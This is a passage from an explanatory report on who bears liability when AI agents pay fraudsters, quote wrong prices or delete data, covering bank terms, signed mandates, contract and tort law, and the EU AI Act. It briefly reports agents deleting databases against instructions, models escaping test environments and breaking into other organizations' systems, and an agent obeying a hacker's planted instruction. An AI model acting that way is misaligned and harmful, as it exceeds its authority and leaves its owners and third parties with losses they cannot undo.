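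RUSI concludes that such a payment may qualify under neither route, because it is too authorized for one and involves too little human decision-making for the other. The claim in the original invoice case would probably be stronger, because the employee believed the invoice was genuine and asked the assistant to pay it, so the fraudster deceived a person as well as the software. Oddly, an owner who glances at a false invoice and approves it may therefore have a stronger claim than one who leaves the decision to an agent, even if neither could have detected the fraud.

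The United States has no general equivalent of the UK's reimbursement rule, so the same small business would usually bear the loss there.

### US banks restrict outside agents

In October 2026, US banks began restricting other companies' AI agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* cited an Axios report that major banks had detected such agents inside accounts. In many cases, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, against the banks' terms.

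Citi said it didn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers could still give certain services read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America limited access while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, and said a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. Its *Terms of Use* already treat using AI agents designed to get around restrictions on its systems as unauthorized entry.

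Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, warns that assistants could automatically move idle cash from checking accounts paying 0.1% on average to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

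The concern about liability can still be sincere, because a bank that must refund unauthorized payments has good reason to keep out software it hasn't tested. A bank could address that concern by allowing read-only access, which would still let an agent tell its user where to earn more. But a ban on all transfers also blocks an agent that can only move money between one person's own accounts, where the risk of fraud is much lower.

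### New terms that make customers responsible

In November, Citi, PNC and Citizens changed their terms to warn customers that they would be responsible for what outside agents did, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Under Citi's terms, customers are also responsible for the actions of hackers who break into the agent or use a login it has leaked. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October.

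Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced somewhat milder wording, effective November 24. Under it, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block certain tools.

Citi exempts its own agents from the added liability, so the same mistake could cost a customer more if another company's agent makes it. Citi can test and monitor its own agents, which is a fair reason for the exemption. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agents even when another company's are better.

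Section 4 of Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers "solely responsible" for instructions from an agent acting on their behalf, and cautions them against using any outside agent. Citi treats those instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave. It also treats any transfer the agent starts as the customer's own, and accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority.

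In the invoice case, the firm would therefore be responsible even if the employee had written "Never pay a new account" and the assistant had ignored it. Section 5 also makes the firm responsible, because it makes customers bear losses from an incorrect account number.

Before the change, Citibank's *Terms & Conditions* for its online service already treated any access with valid codes as authorized, and customers promised not to let anyone else use their codes. The new section mainly rules out the argument that an agent exceeded its instructions.

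### What a bank's terms cannot override

Section 2 of Citibank's agreement makes customers responsible for transfers in their name "to the fullest extent permitted by law". The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits that clause, because an agreement can't waive the rights the Act gives consumers. ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms, notes that terms imposing more liability than the Act permits are unenforceable for accounts the Act covers. It adds that the CFPB has scrutinized banks that treat a transaction as authorized because someone used the customer's credentials.

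Applying these limits to particular cases suggests that Citi's terms would hold in some and fail in others:

| Case | Result under Citi's terms | Likely effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds a consumer's instructions | The consumer pays | Probably the same, because of the access device exception |
| The agent makes a transfer after the consumer has told Citi that it no longer has permission | Section 4 includes no cutoff | The consumer can claim a refund |
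| Hackers use a login they stole from the agent's provider | The consumer pays | Regulation E probably overrides the terms |
| A thief sends a wire from a business account | The business pays | Citi must still show that it followed a reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The first three rows apply to transfers that Regulation E covers, such as those from a personal account to another Citi customer. Much of the agreement concerns wires, which generally fall under Article 4A even when a consumer sends them. Under a disputed reading of the Act, Regulation E would also cover the bank's debit of a consumer's account to fund an online wire. If courts accept that reading, the terms will protect Citi much less.

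Citi's refusal to investigate can also be challenged. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an error, normally within ten business days. Citi can decide not to check an agent's authority before making a transfer, but it can't use section 4 to dismiss a consumer's report of an unauthorized transfer. Citi's own agreement refers to error resolution procedures for transfers between its customers.

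For businesses, Article 4A also restricts what the parties can change by contract. Section 6 of Citi's agreement requires customers to acknowledge that the security procedure is commercially reasonable, but under Article 4A a court decides whether it is. The same section says that customers who don't use Citi's mobile app are declining an additional security procedure. That could help Citi in court, because a bank's position is stronger when a business has refused a better procedure and agreed in writing to accept the risk.

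The wording of section 4 is also disputable. It makes the customer responsible for an agent "acting on my behalf", but a customer could argue that an agent obeying a hacker's planted instruction was no longer acting for them.

Albu reported in October that regulators had privately welcomed the banks' limits on access. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were scrutinizing banks' liability policies for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. A regulator could consistently support the limits on access and oppose the new liability terms, because the limits prevent losses while the terms only decide who bears them.

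### Signed mandates

A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, so it often couldn't honor the customer's instructions even if it wanted to, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy or pay. In Google's original description, a user who is present signs a record of the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs a set of conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The user's device signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record was signed with that secret key and hasn't been changed since.

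Mandates would help most against stolen credentials. A thief who has only a card number can't produce the signature, so a bank or merchant that requires a mandate can refuse the payment.

In the invoice case, the result would depend on where the account number in the mandate came from. If the firm signed a mandate to pay suppliers only at the accounts in its own records, a payment to the fraudster would visibly violate it. If the software copied the new account number from the invoice into the mandate and the employee signed without noticing, the payment to the fraudster would look fully authorized. In RUSI's UK case, a mandate limited to verified accounts would be strong evidence that the owner never consented to the payment.

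A mandate helps least when the agent has misjudged what the user wants. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but a valid signature on the budget doesn't show that the agent chose sensibly.

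Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes mandates that also record priorities and conditions, such as a ban on nonrefundable bookings without asking the user. Other parties to the purchase would need a way to check the relevant conditions without seeing the user's private instructions. Such a mandate would stop the flight booking, since software can check whether a fare is refundable, but it would stop the hotel booking only if the user had thought to specify a distance from the beach.

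The agent might also favor whoever pays its provider. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, modeled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, with disclosure of paid influence. A user can't detect this favoritism by reading the mandate, because a purchase can stay within all the signed limits and still earn the provider a commission.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in mid-November 2026, after shelving an earlier checkout feature. It lets ChatGPT's agents pay merchants, but the user has to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms make the merchant responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the existing protections for card disputes. OpenAI takes no cut of the transactions at launch.

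The approval step gives the vacationer a chance to notice the wrong weekend before paying. It also weakens any later claim that the purchase was unauthorized, because the user agreed to that payment. The card's usual protection against unauthorized use still applies if a thief makes the purchase, and the user can dispute the charge if a fake shop never delivers. But the terms as Wagman describes them give the user no clear claim against OpenAI for a nonrefundable flight that the user approved and the airline provided, even if ChatGPT chose the wrong date.

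Card agreements can produce a similar result for agents that buy without asking. One Citibank credit card agreement makes cardholders pay for transactions by people they have allowed to use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible". A bank would probably want to apply the same rule to software.

Wagman expects the approval step to disappear, and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase does little more than speed up checkout. That argument is persuasive for a $12 box of printer paper that the shop will take back, but much less so for the flights in Wagman's own example, where one question about the dates would have prevented the largest loss.

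### The chip liability shift

Wagman cites a change in who bears the loss from counterfeit cards as a model for agent payments. Card issuers in the United States used to absorb most losses from counterfeit cards in shops. In October 2015 the card networks changed their rules so that the party that hadn't adopted chip technology would bear certain counterfeit losses. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop whose terminal could read only the magnetic stripe, the loss generally moved to the shop's side. If the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank kept the loss. Shops could keep their old terminals, but they had to accept the risk. Wagman calls this a powerful incentive to upgrade.

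A rule for agents could work similarly. If a user disputed a payment that the agent's provider had sent without a signed mandate, the provider would bear the loss. A bank or merchant would bear the loss if it accepted a payment outside the signed limits. In the invoice example, the provider would pay if the assistant had sent the transfer with no mandate, and the bank would pay if it had ignored a mandate limited to known accounts.

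This would work for stolen credentials and payments that break a written limit, since anyone can check afterward whether a valid mandate existed, just as they could check whether a terminal had read the chip. It wouldn't settle the dispute over the hotel, because no device can record whether an agent chose well. The parties would have to argue about what the user meant.

The chip rules applied only to purchases in shops, and card fraud shifted toward online purchases, where no terminal reads the chip. Fraudsters could similarly direct agents toward stablecoin payments if only card payments required a mandate.

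The card networks could impose their rule because banks and merchants had agreed to follow network rules in order to take part. No organization has comparable contracts with all the companies that build agents. The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes in the law unlikely and suggests private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Wagman thinks private standards are good for identity and payment flows but weak on liability, since every party would prefer that another bear the loss. The chip shift shows that a private body can overcome this when it controls access to something everyone needs. The card networks could probably do so again for agents that pay by card, but not for an assistant that sends a bank transfer with its customer's own password.

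## How liability law treats developers, builders and operators

Software has no legal personality, so it can't own money or appear in court. When the assistant pays the fraudster and emails customers the wrong price, the law therefore has to attribute those acts to a person or company. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a US law firm that reviewed the question in June 2026, expects courts to do this with existing doctrines.

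Rules of attribution determine whose act the email was, which mainly affects what the firm owes its customers and its supplier. To recover its loss from the builder or the model developer, the firm needs a different claim, such as negligence, meaning that they took too little care, or product liability, which can make the maker of a defective product pay even if the maker was careful.

### Whose act it was

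US contract law allowed software to form contracts long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, in the wording of the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*.

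The official comments call an electronic agent a tool and make whoever uses it responsible for the results. A comment on section 9 attributes the tool's messages to "the person operating or programing the machine". In the comments' examples, such as an online bookseller, one company does both. With a packaged assistant, the builder does the programming and the firm operates it. The Act's preface says a machine's actions bind its user, which points to the firm. The price email is therefore legally the firm's, as if the employee had typed it.

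The drafters thought programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and said courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They didn't say whether autonomy should make the user more or less responsible.

The Act leaves the bank transfer itself to Article 4A. The firm may also have to pay the supplier's invoice again, because sending the $4,800 to a fraudster doesn't normally settle the debt.

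Courts have already dealt with this kind of fraud when the victim was a person rather than an AI agent. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into the seller's email and got a car dealer to wire more than $700,000 for 20 vehicles to the wrong account. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side's carelessness had let the fraud succeed. If a court took the same approach to the invoice, the supplier might share the loss if the false details came from its own hacked mailbox. The firm would have to explain why its assistant didn't compare the account numbers.

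### Wrong prices and the law of mistake

An email that announces a price usually only invites orders, so the firm could refuse to sell at $12. But if the assistant also handles the replies and accepts a customer's order for ten units, the firm may have a contract under section 14 to sell for $120 what it meant to sell for $1,200.

The rule about errors in Section 10 of the Act protects the customer. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. For example, a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 could cancel if they promptly told the firm, returned the goods and had gained nothing from them. The firm can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by having the assistant repeat the order and ask the customer to confirm it, as the comments recommend.

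The rule doesn't cover mistakes made by the electronic agent. The comments generally leave those to the ordinary law of mistake, under which a party can often escape a contract if the other side had reason to know of the error. A customer who paid $115 last month has good reason to doubt a price of $12. If the assistant had written $105, the customer would have had no reason to doubt it, and the firm would probably have to deliver. A court could also decide that a firm that lets software quote prices without review has accepted the risk of wrong ones.

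A consumer whose agent books a flight for the wrong weekend is in a weak position for the same reason. The agent made the error, so section 10's right to cancel doesn't apply, and the airline couldn't have known the consumer wanted different dates.

It is harder to say what a party had reason to know when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at roughly 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known, found that the programmer had not known of a mistake, and refused to undo the trades. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it would reveal little about a language model, because nobody who trained the model thought about the price of a particular firm's goods.

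### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on software that misinforms a customer. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

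Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

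Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two fares Rivers lists add up to C$10 more than the total used to calculate the damages, so the award seems slightly too low.)

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Steve Hedley, a law professor who brought it to other academics' attention, described it as low-level and "rather superficially analyzed" (Hedley, 2024). Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether better-drafted terms would have protected it. Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the airline had taken too little care to make its chatbot accurate, so the ruling doesn't make a company automatically liable for every false sentence its software writes.

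In the price example, a customer who turned down a competitor's offer because of the firm's email could make the same argument. Reliance has to be reasonable, which would be difficult to show for a price of $12 and much easier for $105.

### When the assistant disobeys

Under the ordinary law of agency, a business is bound by acts it authorized and by acts that its own conduct led an outsider to think it had authorized. A business that told its AI assistant never to announce a price without approval could therefore still be bound by a price the assistant announced, if the business's conduct led a customer to think the assistant was allowed to announce it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to treat an AI agent's settings and instructions as evidence of what the business actually authorized. A business that repeatedly let the assistant do something without objecting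 may have implicitly authorized it.

The instruction would probably not help the firm against its customers, who received an email from the firm's address and couldn't see the system prompt. The firm could also lose its defense if it knowingly kept the money from orders at the wrong price, because a court could find that it had accepted the assistant's act after the fact.

Treating the assistant as a tool is stricter for the firm than treating it like an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee had no authority and that the outsider should have known this. A tool has no authority to exceed, so under the comments to the 1999 Act its user is responsible for the result.

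A software supplier can sometimes be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. A federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used the tools. The case gives only indirect support for holding a builder liable for a payment, because the court had not decided whether Workday discriminated and the theory depends on employment discrimination law.

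### Is a missing confirmation step negligent?

A plaintiff claiming negligence in California must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Whether the harm was foreseeable matters to both duty and causation. The builder would struggle to argue that the invoice fraud was unforeseeable, because criminals changed bank details on invoices long before AI agents existed, and OpenAI's current Model Spec uses the same situation as an example.

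Whether a missing confirmation step is a breach depends partly on its cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Failing to take a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that works only some of the time, P should be the reduction in probability that it achieves.

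Suppose one payment in 100 to an unfamiliar account is fraudulent, the average loss is $4,800, and an employee who gets a clear question catches 60% of the frauds. Asking about a payment prevents an expected loss of $28.80 (0.01 × 0.6 × $4,800) and costs about $2 of the employee's time, so leaving out the question looks careless. For accounts the firm has paid before, the chance of fraud might be one in 100,000. Asking would then prevent about three cents of loss per payment, and a builder could reasonably leave the question out.

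Courts don't apply the formula mechanically and also consider what similar companies do. That helps the firm, because the major agent platforms already offer a way to pause for approval. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the standard to rise as practices mature, so a design that seems reasonable now may later count as negligent.

The firm must also show that a confirmation step would probably have prevented the loss. In an Anthropic experiment on its coding agent, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A builder could cite that figure to argue that the employee would have clicked "Allow" anyway. The firm's best answer would be that a proper request would have shown the old and new account numbers side by side. That answer implies that a builder who added only a vague approval request wouldn't have taken adequate care either.

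A claim against the model developer is harder. The developer had no contact with the firm and didn't know its suppliers. Every model makes mistakes, so one bad tool call doesn't prove careless training. The firm would need stronger evidence, such as test results showing that the developer knew the model often sent payments to changed supplier accounts and released it without telling builders.

### California removes one defense

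Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316). In the invoice case, this rule would cover the model developer, the builder and the firm.

The law creates no new duty. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another claim. Under the existing rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, people are responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the new prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

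So the builder couldn't defend itself in court by arguing that the assistant had acted alone, but it could argue that a fraudster had forged the invoice or that the firm had never loaded its suppliers' old account numbers. If a court accepted the negligence claim but put 40% of the fault on the firm, the firm could recover at most $2,880 of the $4,800.

The hard cases will involve defendants who say that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The law permits arguments about foreseeability, but this one can closely resemble the forbidden defense that the AI acted autonomously. Courts could distinguish the two by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, even if not the specific error. For example, a builder can foresee that some invoice will mislead its assistant without knowing which one.

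### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

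An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer is a company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it and markets it under its own name. The assistant's manufacturer is therefore the builder, not a firm that merely switches it on. The model developer can also be liable if the builder integrated its model as a component and the model is defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability, which could apply to a business that rebuilds an agent and passes it on.

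A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, instructions, security and ability to learn after release. The manufacturer also remains responsible for later defects in software it still controls, including those caused by an update or a missing security update. If an assistant deletes a customer's files, a claimant could argue that it was defective because it lacked a confirmation step or a recovery period.

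AI systems are difficult for outsiders to examine, so the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules are generous to claimants but cover only certain losses:

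- Death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm.
- Damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for professional purposes.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

Only damage suffered by a natural person can be compensated. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that this limit was already in the European Commission's proposal. An insurer that has paid that person can take over the claim.

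The small firm therefore cannot recover damages under the directive, because it is a company and because it lost only money. A consumer who lost $4,800 to the same fraud could not recover either, since the directive's preamble excludes purely financial loss as a basis for liability. PocketOS could not have used these rules to claim for its deleted database, because it was a company's professional data.

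A consumer whose AI assistant permanently deleted family photographs would have the clearest claim. If the consumer could restore them from a backup for free, there would be little or nothing to compensate. A freelancer who kept work documents and family photographs in one account could claim for the photographs but not for the documents, because the law doesn't cover data with any professional use.

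The firm may still have a claim under its own country's law. The directive leaves national rules on warranties and fault in place, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. But those rules differ between countries, and a warranty claim depends on what the builder promised.

### Losing only money

US tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, reaches a similar result through the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a person who has suffered no injury or property damage generally can't recover financial losses in tort. The rule keeps one accident from creating an unlimited number of claims, and it leaves buyers and sellers to divide commercial risks in their contracts.

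The California Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued for lost income. The court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage, even though their losses were foreseeable.

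If courts treat agents the same way, most of the losses in this example will fall outside both systems:

| Loss | EU directive | US tort claim against the builder |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's $4,800 | No | Probably barred |
| The firm's lost revenue from orders at $12 | No | Probably barred |
| A consumer's $4,800 paid to a fraudster | No | Probably barred |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
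| A consumer's family photographs, with no backup | Yes | Uncertain for the same reason |

The US rule has exceptions, which vary by state. Some courts allow a claim when the parties had a special relationship, and many allow one when somebody relied on a careless false statement. *Moffatt* involved a claim of the second kind, under Canadian law, for a purely financial loss. A builder might face such a claim if it assured the firm that the assistant checked every bank account when no such check existed.

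These rules can leave the firm with losses that it cannot fully recover from the builder. Customers can hold the firm to a contract that its assistant made, or complain that they relied on an email the assistant sent. If the firm then seeks compensation, it will often have to rely on its contract with the builder rather than on tort law, and that contract may cap what the builder owes.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

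The Federal Trade Commission enforces US consumer protection law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026 (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that in cases where AI companies had described systems as escaping human control, the audit trails showed that the systems had done what they were told.

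That description doesn't fit every case. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to leave his live systems alone, and by his account it deleted the database anyway. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that description. As Brinsa argues about PocketOS, the agent broke written rules, but its power to act came from access that people had created.

FTC Chairman Ferguson wants to apply existing product liability and consumer protection law before Congress considers new rules, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The FTC has also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reportedly over incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. Ferguson's remarks at a conference emphasized audit trails, but they bind neither the courts nor the FTC, so Zweifel-Keegan goes too far in thinking they create a de facto federal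 standard for keeping detailed logs. Ferguson has still signaled that he would look unfavorably on a company that can't show who authorized an action.

Ferguson hasn't always favored holding toolmakers responsible. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it did so partly because the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know its users would break the law.

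The two positions are compatible. Rytr's users would have been the ones deceiving consumers, but when an agent sends an unauthorized payment, no other person has chosen to send it. By the same reasoning, though, a model developer could argue it supplied a general-purpose tool and the builder decided to connect it to a bank. The builder would be easier to pursue, especially if it had advertised a safeguard that didn't work. On the day of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported an FTC case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do.

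### What courts have and haven't decided

A 2026 ruling concerns an agent's actions, but only its access to a website. Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to Amazon accounts at users' request and shopped for them. On March 9, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and state computer misuse laws, because Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The court relied on an earlier decision that a platform can shut out another company's software even if users share their passwords with it.

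The court treated the agent's access as Perplexity's own act, although users had asked for it. A bank that forbids outside agents might try the same claim against the builder of the firm's assistant. But the order was preliminary, and by June the case was before a federal appeals court. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out that the reasoning lets platforms veto the tools people use with their own accounts. The order also doesn't address who would pay if Comet bought the wrong item.

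Computer misuse laws are harder to apply when nobody intended the access. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. That requirement matters for the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Stan (2026) wrote that August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody was sure who was liable for them. The victims could claim negligence without proving intent, but the economic loss rule might block the claim if they had lost only money.

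No court appears to have decided who must pay when an agent built on a language model sends money to a fraudster, emails a wrong price or deletes a company's data. Courts also appear not to have ruled on whether leaving out a confirmation step is negligent, or on how far AB 316 limits the defense that an agent's actions were unpredictable. Many of these disputes may never produce a ruling, because a lawsuit over $4,800 would usually cost more than the firm could win, and larger customers often settle privately with their suppliers.

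## Duties set in advance by regulators and contracts

Without a lawsuit, the small firm depends mostly on duties set before the payment. A regulator can require the builder to give people a way to stop the agent, and a contract can set how much the builder will pay if the agent causes harm.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, and divides those duties mainly between providers and deployers. The builder is the provider because it develops the assistant and markets it under its own name, and the firm is the deployer. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the European Commission has confirmed that the Act covers AI agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject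 to RIA* (2026).

If the assistant were high-risk, three articles would matter most:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | The builder includes a stop control and a way to refuse a payment |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs | The model developer tells the builder about known weaknesses |
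| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions for use, assigning oversight to competent people with authority, monitoring the system, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | The firm names an employee who may refuse payments, and keeps the records |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance, but it does require oversight measures to match the system's risks and degree of autonomy. The better reading is that an agent making instant transfers needs approval beforehand, because an employee who presses a stop button after a transfer is too late to stop it. A builder might still argue that a stop button is enough, and nobody has yet had to settle the point.

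The research is similarly vague. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that they commonly call for human oversight without stating who reviews what, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. Article 26 deals with the reviewer's competence and authority, but it doesn't guarantee that the employee will see the old account number next to the new one.

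A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the firm sets up its email assistant to read job applications and send rejections. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm could take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14, for software it didn't write. The original builder would normally have to cooperate with the firm, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do in one sentence of the product's terms. The firm could then have duties it has little means of meeting.

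### Whether an invoice agent is high-risk

Stand-alone systems count as high-risk when their purpose falls in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Paying a supplier and announcing a price to customers are in none of these fields, so an agent that does these tasks is probably not high-risk.

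Neither the size of a loss nor its permanence determines whether an agent is classified as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants may fall under the high-risk rules even if it can't send an email, while one that can empty a company's bank account may not. But when the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to weigh how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission can add uses only within the fields already listed, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

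In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional materials, contract terms and instructions, and foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of that purpose. The guidelines also treat several systems that feed one decision as a single system, so a builder couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent summarize job applications and another choose among them.

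### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Chaturvedi and colleagues incorrectly write that the duties have applied since August 2026, the original start date.

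The amendment also clarifies a grace period. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A builder that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years under the old rules.

In practice few agents stay the same for that long, since builders replace the underlying model, rewrite the system prompt and add tools. People will disagree about which of these counts as a significant change of design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and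 affected people. This is good advice for low-risk agents too. An inventory of the small firm's assistant would list "bank transfer to any account number", which might prompt someone to ask why the tool isn't limited to certain accounts.

### What remains for an ordinary agent

Some duties apply whatever the risk class:

- Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendment, they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
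- Since August 2, 2026, providers of agents that deal with customers have had a duty to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains.
- Nobody may use an agent for a prohibited purpose, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation.
- Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks, including those from autonomous action and tool use. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

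None of these duties requires anyone to add a confirmation step before the $4,800 payment. A customer might learn that software wrote the email about the price and still order at $12. For the most common business agents, the AI Act leaves it almost entirely to the companies involved to prevent irreversible mistakes.

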